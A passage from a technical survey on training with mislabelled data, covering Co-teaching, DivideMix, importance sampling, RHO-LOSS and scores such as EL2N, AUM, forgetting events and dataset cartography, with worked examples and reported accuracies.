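| 45% of each class, all to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The advantage over MentorNet is largest in the last row, where the errors form a pattern that a network can learn. A method that estimates the flip probabilities and corrects the loss did even better at 20% corruption, scoring 84.6%, but it fell to 6.6% on the patterned errors.

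Han and colleagues also varied how much of each batch Co-teaching drops. On MNIST with 45% patterned errors, dropping 45% gave 87.6% accuracy, dropping 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping 68% gave 69.5%. Dropping somewhat more than the true corruption rate helped, probably because it removed wrong labels that the ranking had placed too low, but dropping 68% discarded too much data. So knowing ε exactly is not enough to set the best cutoff.

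*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) replaces the fixed fraction with a model of the losses. At each epoch it fits two bell curves to the losses of all training examples, one for small losses and one for large. The probability that a label is clean is the small-loss curve's share of the combined height at that loss. Suppose the curves have means of 0.2 and 0.8 on a normalized scale, standard deviations of 0.15, and weights of 75% and 25%. A loss of 0.4 gives a clean probability of 0.98, a loss of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a loss of 0.6 gives 0.17. In most of the paper's experiments, labels with a probability of at least 0.5 count as clean, so the method doesn't need to know the corruption rate in advance.

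As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the division made by the other, but DivideMix keeps every image. It replaces the suspicious labels with predictions from both networks. It blends each remaining label with the network's own prediction, giving the prediction more weight when the clean probability is lower.

The mixture works only if the losses form two groups. Li and colleagues first trained on all of CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. When they changed 40% of labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse, the network fitted many of the wrong labels in that time, and most losses ended up near zero. They added a penalty on confident predictions during these epochs, which spread the losses out enough for the mixture to work.

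When half the CIFAR-10 labels were redrawn at random, leaving about 45% of all labels wrong, DivideMix averaged 94.4% accuracy over the last ten epochs, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. With the 40% confusions between similar classes, DivideMix averaged 92.1% and ordinary training 72.3%. Much of that second gain came from repairing labels, since accuracy fell to 86.3% without the blending step.

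### What the small-loss subset is worth

Horváth and colleagues tested the selection part of DivideMix on its own. Under high-norm flips of 25% of the labels, they averaged the clean probabilities from three proxies and kept the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the highest averages. Only about 6 of the 12,500 labels in this subset (0.05%) were wrong. A network trained on it reached 77.4% accuracy, less than three points above one trained on a random quarter with 25% wrong labels.

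The subset was almost free of errors, but its images were too easy. When every label in the data set was correct, a random quarter gave 87.8%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the high-norm flips replaced the correct labels on the hardest images. But keeping images ranked near the middle by loss from the same corrupted data gave 85.9%, even though 3.6% of their labels were wrong.

The full DivideMix method remained competitive in this 2026 comparison, reaching 84.8%. This was about the same as the preprint's own sampling method at 84.5%, but DivideMix took 4.8 times as long to train. When stopped after roughly the same training time, it had reached 83.7%. The comparison used the official code without tuning most of its settings for this corruption, so DivideMix might do somewhat better. Small-loss selection thus still works well for deciding which labels to distrust, provided that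 the images stay in training, but it discards too much when used as a pruning rule.

### Hard examples, easy examples and wrong ones

Hard examples with correct labels carry much of the information that a network still lacks, but they are difficult to tell from mislabelled examples by loss alone. Paul and colleagues measured how the difficulty of training examples affects accuracy by sorting CIFAR-10 by EL2N and training on a sliding window that always held 40% of the data. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder examples, until it included the very hardest. The best window left out about the 500 hardest images, many of which had odd angles, unusual backgrounds or doubtful labels. With 10% of the labels randomized, the best window left out more. Paul and colleagues suggest using a validation set to choose both ends of the window, but a defender without trusted labels doesn't have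 a reliable validation set.

Even with correct labels, the hardest examples are not always the best to keep. Horváth and colleagues trained networks on different quarters of two uncorrupted data sets.

| Quarter kept, all labels correct | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest (highest EL2N) | 83.6% | 30.6% |
| Random | 87.8% | 63.1% |
| Easiest (widest margins) | 80.6% | 55.3% |

Hard examples beat easy ones on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100. A quarter of CIFAR-100 has an average of only 125 images per class, a tenth as many as a quarter of CIFAR-10, and that may be too few to learn a class from its unusual members. The two experiments also used different networks, so the number of images may not be the whole explanation. When Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply after keeping only a very small fraction of the data, they similarly suspected that the hardest examples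 alone leave out whole subpopulations.

Whether keeping the easiest examples helps also depends on the corruption rate. With the human labels of CIFAR-10N, keeping the easiest quarter did 5.2 points worse than keeping a random quarter when 9% of the labels were wrong, but 14.6 points better when 40% were. Horváth and colleagues conclude that a useful score must be non-monotone in the loss, with low values for the examples that are hardest for every proxy and high values for the informative ones.

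A one-dimensional example shows why hard examples are valuable and why a filter loses them. It has 1,000 inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the right label is "positive" above 0.50 and "negative" below. When all labels are correct, only the inputs next to 0.50 determine the threshold. The hardest quarter of the inputs, from about 0.375 to 0.625, is therefore enough to locate it, while the easiest quarter only narrows it to somewhere between 0.125 and 0.875.

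Now suppose 50 labels are flipped at random and a proxy puts the threshold at 0.52. The 250 examples with the largest losses include all 50 wrong labels, so 20% of them are mislabelled, compared with 5% overall. With two classes, a loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, exactly when the proxy predicts the other label. Dropping every example with a loss above 0.69 removes about 49 of the wrong labels, but also about 19 correctly labelled inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. Those inputs are the only evidence that the proxy's threshold is too high, so nothing in the remaining data would push a retrained network to lower it.

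A cutoff just high enough to keep those 19 inputs would let in only one or two wrong labels, because few random errors fall that close to the threshold. But if an adversary relabels the 50 inputs between 0.50 and 0.55 as "negative", a proxy can learn the relabelling as a pattern, as with the fully relabelled mushroom species, and the losses on those inputs will then be small.

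## Importance sampling and how it sends training to corrupted examples

A filter strict enough to remove the wrong labels also removes correctly labelled examples that nothing else in the data can replace. Importance sampling seems to avoid this problem because it keeps every example, usually drawing those with a higher gradient norm or loss more often. Sampling by gradient norm gives the least noisy steps when labels are correct, but sampling by either measure devotes a large part of training to the wrong labels when the data contains them.

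### The sampler with the least variance

Suppose example i comes up with probability qᵢ and the network takes a step along g = ∇fᵢ/(Nqᵢ). Averaged over the draws, this is

E[g] = Σᵢ qᵢ · ∇fᵢ/(Nqᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ = ∇R,

where R is the mean loss over the training set. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of q that gives every example a positive probability. The choice of q does affect how widely the steps scatter around ∇R. Their variance is

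E‖g − ∇R‖² = E‖g‖² − ‖∇R‖²,

and only the first term, the second moment, depends on q:

E‖g‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖²/qᵢ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the minimum. Write each norm ‖∇fᵢ‖ as the product of ‖∇fᵢ‖/√qᵢ and √qᵢ. Then

(Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖)² ≤ (Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖²/qᵢ) · (Σᵢ qᵢ) = Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖²/qᵢ,

because the probabilities sum to 1. The two sides are equal exactly when the two factors are proportional to each other, which means qᵢ ∝ ‖∇fᵢ‖. With that choice every weighted step has the same length, namely the mean gradient norm.

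Under the optimal sampler, the second moment is the square of the mean norm, whereas under uniform sampling it is the mean of the squared norms. The difference is the variance of the norms across the data set, so the optimal sampler helps most when the norms are very unequal. For example, if a tenth of the examples have norm 1.36, like the mislabelled cat of the previous section, and the rest have norm 0.20, the mean norm is 0.316. The second moment is then 0.221 under uniform sampling and less than half that, 0.316² ≈ 0.100, under the optimal sampler.

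Peilin Zhao and Tong Zhang derived the gradient-norm rule for stochastic optimization in *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014). Because the norms change at every step, in practice they used fixed upper bounds instead. The Kaczmarz algorithm, from numerical linear algebra, solves a system of linear equations by correcting for one equation at a time, and it converges faster when it picks the equations with unequal probabilities. Needell, Srebro and Ward extended this idea to SGD on convex objectives in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (2013) and proved convergence results.

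The theory is still developing. The best sampler depends on the final weights w, which themselves depend on the sampler used in training. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) deals with this circularity by updating the solution and the sampler's parameters together, aiming for the sampler with the least variance at the final solution.

### Approximations for deep networks

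The exact rule would require the gradient norm of all N examples before every step, which takes far more computation than the step itself. Computing only the losses would still take too much. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) points out that each loss requires a full forward pass through the network, and proposes training a small second network alongside the first to predict each example's importance.

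In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), Katharopoulos and Fleuret score only a large random batch of candidates. They run a forward pass on this batch and compute an upper bound on each candidate's gradient norm, using only the gradient at the last layer. They then sample a smaller batch in proportion to these bounds and weight the sampled gradients to correct for the uneven sampling. The method is therefore unbiased, and a poor bound only increases the variance.

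Two other methods omit the importance weights that would correct for unequal sampling probabilities, so they are biased towards examples with large losses. In *Online batch selection for faster training of neural networks* (2015), Loshchilov and Hutter rank the examples by their most recently computed loss and draw the higher-ranked ones more often. Selective-Backprop, which Angela Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Accelerating deep learning by focusing on the biggest losers* (2019), runs the forward pass on every example but runs the backward pass, which takes more compute, only on some, with a probability that rises with the loss.

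This bias amounts to a different training objective. If a sampler draws examples in proportion to their loss and gives every step the same weight, the expected step is proportional to

Σᵢ fᵢ ∇fᵢ = ∇(½ Σᵢ fᵢ²),

so the network minimizes the mean squared loss instead of the mean loss. The 2017 paper makes a similar connection between importance sampling and minimizing a soft version of the largest loss, and presents it as a way to improve generalization. With wrong labels it is dangerous. In the previous section's table, the mislabelled cat had a loss of 3.51 and the correctly labelled one a loss of 0.05, so this objective multiplies the pull of the wrong label by 70 relative to the right one, on top of its larger gradient.

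### RHO-LOSS

RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss) is also biased, but its score was designed with wrong labels in mind. Sören Mindermann and colleagues introduced it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022). They use a second model to tell wrong or ambiguous labels apart from examples that the network can still learn. They train this reference model on separate held-out data. At each step, the method draws a large batch of candidates, computes

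score = (loss under the current network) − (loss under the reference model)

for each, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. They call the second term the irreducible loss, because data drawn from elsewhere could not reduce it further. The table gives invented losses for five kinds of example.

| Example | Loss, current network | Loss, reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
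| Hard, right label | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Random wrong label | 3.50 | 3.40 | 0.10 |
| Random wrong label, partly memorized | 1.00 | 3.40 | −2.40 |
| Wrong label that follows a pattern | 3.50 | 0.30 | 3.20 |

In the first four rows, the method works as intended. It skips the learned example and both random errors and trains on the hard one. It also avoids the feedback loop of small-loss selection, because memorizing a wrong label lowers the example's score.

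The last row covers the case where an adversary has also corrupted the held-out data. Random errors in the held-out data do not help a model predict random errors elsewhere. But if an adversary relabels a whole mushroom species as poisonous, and the held-out data come from the same source, the reference model learns the false rule and gives the false labels a small loss. The mislabeled examples then look like ones the network can learn but has not yet learned, so RHO-LOSS would prioritize them unless someone has checked the held-out labels.

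The method also takes more compute per step. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) counts a forward pass through the main network for every candidate and another for every selected example. If each step selects 32 examples out of 320, that is 352 forward passes instead of 32. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is a little over four times that of uniform training. *No Train No Gain* (2023), an independent evaluation of efficient training methods, also lists the compute needed to train the reference model and run it once over the training set, but leaves this out of its comparisons because many training runs can share it. Mindermann and colleagues had in mind a setting where spare machines score the candidates in parallel, which avoids the extra time but still uses the extra compute.

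### The least variance around the wrong average

Weights keep a sampler unbiased, but only for the gradient of the risk on the labels it is given. Call that risk R, and let R* be the risk the same examples would have with their right labels. The squared error of a step, measured from the gradient we actually want, is

E‖g − ∇R*‖² = E‖g − ∇R‖² + ‖∇R − ∇R*‖².

The variance-optimal sampler minimizes the first term. No unbiased sampler changes the second, and neither does a larger batch.

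The second term can easily be the larger one. The last layer adds a vector of constants, b, to the logits. The gradient with respect to b is exactly p − y, so changing a label from "cat" to "dog" changes it by (1, −1, 0), whatever the network predicts. If a tenth of the examples are cats labelled as dogs, the b component of ∇R − ∇R* is 0.1 · (1, −1, 0), which has a squared length of 0.02. With the norms from the earlier example and a batch of 128, sampling noise contributes at most 0.221/128 ≈ 0.0017 under uniform sampling and 0.100/128 ≈ 0.0008 under the optimal sampler. The better sampler removes less than 0.001 from an error of more than 0.02. Label errors spread evenly over all classes cancel out in b, but not in the weights that multiply the features.

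The same limit applies to an unbiased sampler that avoids wrong labels. If it samples a mislabelled image half as often, it must double the image's weight each time, so the wrong label still counts fully in the objective. To remove that label from the objective, the sampler would have to drop the reweighting or set the image's sampling probability to zero.

### The visit identity

Horváth and colleagues give an exact formula for how often a sampler visits corrupted examples. It applies to any non-negative score sᵢ, including the loss and the gradient norm. Let s̄ be the mean score over the data set, and let x be the mean score of the corrupted examples divided by s̄. To keep low-scoring examples from disappearing, the sampler adds the same small amount, ξs̄, to every score:

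qᵢ = (sᵢ + ξs̄) / ((1 + ξ)Ns̄).

The denominator is the sum of the smoothed scores, so the probabilities sum to 1. There are εN corrupted examples, and by the definition of x their scores sum to εN · xs̄. Adding up their probabilities gives the visit share:

(εN · xs̄ + εN · ξs̄) / ((1 + ξ)Ns̄) = ε(x + ξ)/(1 + ξ).

This is above ε exactly when x is above 1, whatever the smoothing. Since s̄ is an average over both groups, x is above 1 exactly when corrupted examples score higher on average than clean ones. Only these averages matter, so sampling can draw corrupted examples too often even when most of them score low, if a few have enormous scores.

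With ε = 0.10 and the mean norms of 1.36 and 0.20 used above, the overall mean is 0.1 × 1.36 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.316, so x = 1.36/0.316 ≈ 4.3. Without smoothing, the corrupted tenth of the data takes up 0.1 × 4.3 = 43% of the training steps. Smoothing with ξ = 0.1 lowers this share only to 40%. Smoothing with ξ = 1 lowers it to 27%, but half the sampling is then uniform.

Smoothing also limits the weights. Every example has a probability of at least ξ/((1 + ξ)N), so no weight 1/(Nqᵢ) can exceed 1 + 1/ξ, which is 11 when ξ = 0.1. Without smoothing, an example whose score was close to zero when the probabilities were set could produce an arbitrarily large step once its gradient had grown.

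### Gradient-norm sampling on CIFAR-10

Horváth and colleagues tested gradient-norm sampling on CIFAR-10 with the VGG-19 network. They first trained one VGG-19 for 20 epochs on the corrupted labels and used it to compute the exact gradient norm of every image. These norms, smoothed with ξ = 0.1, set the sampling probabilities throughout a new 160-epoch run. They multiplied each sampled loss by its exact importance weight, without clipping. This makes the sampler unbiased, but it has the least variance only while the precomputed norms are close to the current ones.

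Under high-norm flips, the visit share was 71.8% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 83.4% when 25% were. By the identity, x was 7.8 and 3.6 respectively, so the mislabelled images had mean norms about 32 and 25 times those of the correctly labelled ones. The second x is smaller only because x cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. Over 160 epochs at the higher corruption rate, the sampler visited an average mislabelled image about 530 times and an average correctly labelled one about 35 times, compared with 160 times for each under uniform sampling.

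The table gives the final test accuracy, averaged over several runs. The first three rows come from an earlier version of the preprint and the last two from the current one. Where both versions report uniform training in the same setting, their results agree to within half a point.

| Labels | Uniform sampling | Gradient-norm sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| High-norm flips, 10% | 86.3% | 10.0% |
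| High-norm flips, 25% | 74.5% | 10.0% |
| Random flips, 10% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Random flips, 25% | 77.7% | 86.0% |

Even with correct labels, the sampler lost nearly three points, so the variance argument did not carry over to a deep network with frozen scores. Under high-norm flips the sampler was useless, which Horváth and colleagues attributed to its drawing mislabeled examples too often.

Something else also seems to have gone wrong in the high-norm runs, which all ended at exactly 10.00% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so a network that gives every image the same label gets this score. Scores vary more when networks have learned many wrong labels. Training on the quarter of the data with the highest EL2N scores, 87% of it mislabelled, gave an average of 9.4% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The gradient-norm runs look more like training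 that broke down altogether.

The weights could have caused such a breakdown. At the start of training, all gradients are roughly similar in size, so the second moment of the steps is about the average weight times its value under uniform sampling. When corrupted images receive 83.4% of visits, clean images come up 0.22 times as often as under uniform sampling. Their average weight is therefore at least 1/0.22, or 4.5, and the average over all images is at least 3.5. Horváth and colleagues' own disagreement-based sampler had an average weight of 2.8, and in some runs its accuracy fell to chance in the first epoch. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs prevented this. Applying the same warm-up to gradient-norm sampling would show how much of the collapse is due to wrong labels and how much to unstable steps.

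### The RHO-LOSS tests

Horváth and colleagues also tested samplers that use the RHO-LOSS score but differ from the published method, which picks the top examples from a fresh batch of candidates at every step and applies no weights. In their preprint, a small reference network trains on 5,000 held-out images, and the score is the target network's loss minus the reference network's, with negative values set to zero. The sampler draws from the whole data set in proportion to this score, with the same smoothing and exact weights as the other samplers, and recomputes the scores only every five epochs. A variant that uses less compute replaces the target's loss with the average loss of the proxies and never updates it.

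The earlier version of the preprint gives these test accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Labels | Held-out reference, scores updated | Proxy losses, scores fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 36.3% ± 45.6 | 20.2% ± 17.7 |
| High-norm flips, 10% | 60.0% ± 43.3 | 22.8% ± 22.1 |
| High-norm flips, 25% | 31.3% ± 36.9 | 10.0% ± 0.0 |

The averages may combine two very different outcomes. Three runs ending at 10%, 10% and 89% would have exactly the mean and spread in the first cell. The second cell in that column matches one run at 10% and two at 85%, and the third matches two runs at 10% and one at 74%. If these were the results, each run with the updated scores either failed completely or ended within about five points of uniform training.

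The failures also occur with correct labels, so wrong labels cannot be their main cause. Horváth and colleagues rule out here the explanation they give for gradient-norm sampling. They suggest instead that the sampler concentrates on a small set of examples with positive scores, which the network then memorizes. The weights may again be part of the problem, because if most scores are zero, most images have weights close to the cap of 11. The method in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* has no such weights and updates its scores at every step. The results are therefore evidence against turning the RHO-LOSS score into a weighted sampler in this way, but they provide little evidence about how well the published method works with wrong labels.

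### Why random flips give the opposite result

The results for random flips don't fit the visit-share explanation well. Gradient-norm sampling again visits wrongly labeled examples more often than uniform sampling, yet its final accuracy is 1.5 points higher at 10% corruption and 8.3 points higher at 25%. The gain at 25% is too large to attribute to chance. The final accuracy there, 86.0%, also exceeds the 84.8% that uniform sampling reached in its best epoch, so gradient-norm sampling did more than prevent late memorization.

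We cannot tell from a visit share above ε whether accuracy will fall, because the importance weights shrink the steps on examples that are sampled more often. In the example with mean norms of 1.36 and 0.20, uniform sampling spends 10% of its steps on wrong labels, with an average length of 1.36. The optimal sampler spends 43% of its steps on them, each of length 0.316. The product is 0.136 in both cases. For a given state of the network, the wrong labels make the same expected contribution to the update under both samplers, which differ only in how they divide it into steps.

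For methods without weights, a higher visit share does give wrong labels more influence on training. If the same sampler drops its weights, the 43% of steps taken on wrong labels have length 1.36, and the other 57% have length 0.20. Wrong labels then account for 84% of the total step length, up from 43% with the weights. The visit identity therefore describes a much more serious problem for Selective-Backprop or online batch selection than for the weighted sampler that Horváth and colleagues tested.

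With the weights in place, a sampler can affect the result only through the noise in its steps and anything else that depends on which images appear together. These effects should fade on a simple enough problem, and the choice of sampler hardly mattered in a synthetic test from the preprint's earlier version. The test used 2,000 points in 20 dimensions and a linear classifier, whose loss has a single minimum. With 10% random flips, gradient-norm sampling reached 87.2% and uniform sampling 86.2%, a gap well within the variation between runs. With 10% high-norm flips, both fell below 25%.

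In a deep network, the sampler can affect training in more ways, including by adding noise, which can act as a regularizer. The scores stay fixed while the gradients change, so the weighted steps become uneven, and an occasional heavily weighted step on a clean image may disrupt labels that the network has begun to memorize. This would help when labels are randomly flipped and hurt when they are not, which fits the loss of nearly three points with correct labels.

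Another possible explanation is batch normalization, which this VGG-19 uses. It rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch, and the importance weights are not used in that calculation. Under high-norm flips at 25%, an average batch of 128 contains about 107 mislabelled images, nearly all of them unusually hard. At test time, the network then processes ordinary images with internal scales set for hard ones. Under random flips the mislabelled images are ordinary, so oversampling them should distort the scales much less. This would help explain why the two corruptions give opposite results, but like the noise explanation, it is a conjecture.

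The best evidence that how often training visits wrong labels matters comes from the disagreement-based sampler. As Horváth and colleagues reduced its smoothing under high-norm flips at 25%, visits to wrong labels fell to 0.72, 0.57 and then 0.50 times the uniform rate, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.9% and then 84.5%. But reducing the smoothing also raised the average weight from 1.3 to 2.8, which changed the noise in the steps. And when 40% of the labels were wrong, the sampler still visited them 0.82 times as often as uniform sampling, yet it gained 14.9 points, its largest gain in any high-norm test.

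## Scores read from the course of training: EL2N, forgetting and AUM

A mislabelled image of a cat and a correctly labelled image of an unusual dog breed can have the same loss and gradient norm at a given point in training. Their losses may diverge over the full run, because the features the unusual dog shares with other dogs gradually help the network predict its label, while training on other cats makes the network less likely to predict the mislabelled cat's given label. Several scores try to exploit this difference by recording the network's predictions for each example during training.

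### EL2N and AUM on three pictures

The *GraNd* score (gradient norm) of an example at epoch t is the expected length of its gradient,

GraNdₜ = E‖∇f(wₜ)‖,

where the expectation runs over the random starting weights and the random order of the data. The EL2N score (error L2 norm) is the same average of ‖pₜ − y‖, so a forward pass is enough to compute it. Paul and colleagues estimated both expectations by averaging over ten independently trained networks, and usually took EL2N at epoch 10 or 20 of a 200-epoch schedule.

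AUM (area under the margin) follows a single network over many epochs instead. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define the margin as the given label's logit minus the largest other logit, and average it over T epochs:

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (z_y⁽ᵗ⁾ − max_{k≠y} z_k⁽ᵗ⁾).

The margin is positive when the network predicts the given label, so a negative AUM means that a rival class was ahead on average.

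The table follows three invented pictures through four checkpoints of one network. The logits are for cat, dog and frog, in that order.

| Picture | Quantity | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | Logits | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | |
| | ‖p − y‖ | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | |
| | Margin | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
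| Dog-like cat, labelled "cat" | Logits | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | |
| | ‖p − y‖ | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.18 | |
| | Margin | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary cat, labelled "dog" | Logits | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 4, 0) | |
| | ‖p − y‖ | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 0.18 | |
| | Margin | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

For the mislabelled cat at checkpoint 2, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which give a norm of 1.34. The margin is 1 − 4 = −3.

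EL2N is measured at one early checkpoint and averaged over networks. At checkpoint 2 it is 0.11, 1.02 and 1.34 for the three pictures. By checkpoint 4 the network has memorized the wrong label, and the dog-like cat and the mislabelled cat both score 0.18. AUM averages each picture's margin over all checkpoints, so the network's late success in fitting the wrong label does not cancel its earlier failures. Averaging also smooths out fluctuation. Pleiss and colleagues show a clean and a mislabelled CIFAR image whose margins cross several times during training, but whose running averages stay apart after the first few epochs.

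### One score for keeping, one for discarding

EL2N and AUM contain much the same information, but they were designed for opposite purposes. Paul and colleagues looked for the examples a network most needs, so their rule drops examples with low EL2N scores and keeps those with high ones. Pleiss and colleagues looked for wrong labels, so their rule drops examples with low AUM values. If each rule had to drop one of the three pictures, the EL2N rule would drop the ordinary cat with the right label, and the AUM rule would drop the picture with the wrong label.

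EL2N pruning keeps a chosen fraction of the data, often half or less, while AUM cleaning removes only the examples that fall below a cutoff, which may be a few per cent of a well-kept data set. Keeping only the quarter of the data with the highest AUM would leave the easiest pictures. Paul and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and suggest combining them on noisy data. If each rule drops one of the three pictures, the dog-like cat remains, and it is the most useful of the three for training.

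### The original evidence for EL2N

The experiments that introduced these scores date from 2018 to 2022 and are best treated as historical results. Most use small images, and their wrong labels come mostly from flipping labels at random.

Paul and colleagues computed EL2N at epoch 20, dropped the lowest-scoring examples and trained four new networks on the rest. They could remove half of CIFAR-10 or a quarter of CIFAR-100 without losing test accuracy. The networks took the same number of training steps however much data remained, so the result concerns how many distinct examples a network needs, not how much computation pruning saves. Training ten scoring networks for 20 epochs each also takes 200 epochs in total, as many as a full training run. Scores from a single network worked less well. Reusing the scores over several runs can make up for the extra computation, because scores from one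 architecture worked equally well for pruning another's data. Networks left over from a hyperparameter search could also supply the scores.

They also tried three label-free variants of the scores, computed at initialization and at epoch 20. When they pruned half of CIFAR-10, none did significantly better than random pruning. EL2N is therefore useful because it compares a prediction with its label, which also makes it vulnerable to wrong labels.

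Paul and colleagues permuted the labels of 10% of CIFAR-10 and found that the corrupted images tended to have higher EL2N scores than the other images, and higher scores than they had before the corruption. They noted that EL2N could therefore help to identify wrong labels. For pruning, they proposed the sliding window described earlier, which discards both ends of the ranking. With correct labels, leaving out the highest-scoring examples helped when the window held 40% of the data but not when it held 50%, so the right upper limit depends on the keep fraction as well as on the noise.

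Another of their measurements may explain why the highest-scoring examples add so little. They tracked how fast the network's *tangent kernel*, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of different examples, changed from one epoch to the next. It changed faster for examples with higher EL2N scores, but when some labels were wrong, the speed dropped sharply for examples with the very highest scores. They suggest that training may in effect stop fitting these examples.

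### GraNd at initialization does not hold up

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, showed why the 2021 version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* was wrong to claim that GraNd works before any training. Kirsch suspected that GraNd at initialization mostly measures the size of the input. In a linear softmax classifier the gradient norm is ‖p − y‖ · ‖x‖, and before training only ‖x‖, the length of the pixel vector, differs much between examples. On CIFAR-10, GraNd at initialization had a strong rank correlation with this length in three separate implementations. Neither GraNd at initialization nor input length selected better training subsets than random selection, and in one implementation GraNd at initialization did worse than random selection.

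The original result came from a bug in the code that restored saved networks. The code checked whether the requested step number was "true", and the programming language treats zero as false, so a request for the network at step 0 loaded the latest saved network instead. The scores reported for initialization therefore came from trained networks. GraNd at epoch 20 gave about the same results that the paper had reported for epoch 0, and the EL2N results at epoch 20 replicated.

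Kirsch writes EL2N as the *squared* norm, which matters for replication because squaring can change the order of examples when scores are averaged over several networks. The order stays the same for a single network. If two networks give one example norms of 0.1 and 1.3 and another example norms of 0.8 and 0.8, the first has a lower mean norm (0.70 against 0.80) but a higher mean square (0.85 against 0.64).

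### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, proposed an older and coarser score that counts how often a network forgets each example. A *forgetting event* happens when the network misclassifies an example it had classified correctly. The procedure checks an example only when it comes up in a training batch, and adds one to its count if the network has gone from right to wrong since the example's previous appearance. It misses changes between appearances, so the count is a lower bound. Examples that the network never classifies correctly count as forgotten infinitely often.

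Like EL2N, the forgetting score was meant for finding useful examples, and its pruning rule removes the examples forgotten least often. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, 15,628 images (31.3%) were never forgotten in any run once learned, compared with 91.7% on the much easier MNIST. Removing the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 left accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 points. The forgetting ranking needs a longer training run than EL2N. It became stable only after about 75 of 200 epochs, though the order after 25 epochs was already similar.

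Toneva and colleagues then changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The most forgotten examples had wrong labels, and every mislabelled example was forgotten at least once or never learned. In a second experiment, with the original labels, they removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy generally fell more when the removed images were more forgettable, but the trend reversed for the most forgotten images, which suggested that some of them were reducing accuracy.

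The three pictures above show a weakness of the forgetting count. The dog-like cat has one forgetting event, at checkpoint 2. The mislabelled cat has none, because the network first predicts its given label at the last checkpoint and has no time to forget it, so it ties with the ordinary cat. If training had stopped at checkpoint 3, the mislabelled cat would have counted as never learned and moved to the opposite end of the ranking. The 2018 experiment suggests that a network usually forgets memorized labels at least once in a long run, but it may not do so in a short proxy run.

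*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini et al., 2022) uses forgetting to detect memorized labels. A network is trained on one part of the data, A, and then on a separate part, B, until it converges. The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the earliest epoch of the second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again. The network should soon forget a label it merely memorized, because nothing in B supports it, so here a *low* value is suspicious. On synthetic data, forgetting time distinguished rare examples from complex ones, which the time of first learning did not, and it also separated mislabelled examples from the rest better than learning time did.

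This addresses rare examples with correct labels, which loss-based filters handle worst. It requires a second round of training, and scoring the examples in B takes another run with the parts swapped. It also assumes that B does not support the wrong labels. If an adversary has relabelled a whole mushroom species, about half of its photographs will be in B with the same false label, and the network will keep predicting that label.

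### Dataset cartography

Forgetting reduces each prediction to right or wrong. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability of the given label instead, and built their method to diagnose large text data sets. For each example they compute

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y),

variability: σ = √((1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y) − μ)²),

over E epochs, and plot the two against each other. Examples with high confidence and low variability are *easy to learn*, those with low confidence and low variability are *hard to learn*, and those with high variability are *ambiguous*. The hard-to-learn region often contained labelling errors.

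They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on different thirds of WinoGrande to see what each region contributes. Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank, and the model must work out which of two people or things the blank refers to. They tested it on more WinoGrande sentences and on WSC, an independently collected set.

| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
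| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |

Training on the hardest third worked well, even though mislabeled examples tend to fall in that group. WinoGrande's labels had been rigorously checked, so it probably contained few errors, and the result should not carry over to heavily corrupted data. Training failed when it used only the most ambiguous examples and they amounted to less than a quarter of the dataset. Replacing a few of them with easy examples fixed the problem.

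Cartography also depends on when training stops. Over the first three checkpoints in the example, the mislabelled cat has confidence 0.14 and variability 0.08, which puts it in the hard-to-learn region. Including checkpoint 4 raises both values to 0.32. The dog-like cat's variability is only 0.22, so a rule that keeps the most variable examples would now choose the mislabelled cat first. Variability is safe as a pruning score only if measurement ends before memorization begins.

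### How AUM sets its cutoff

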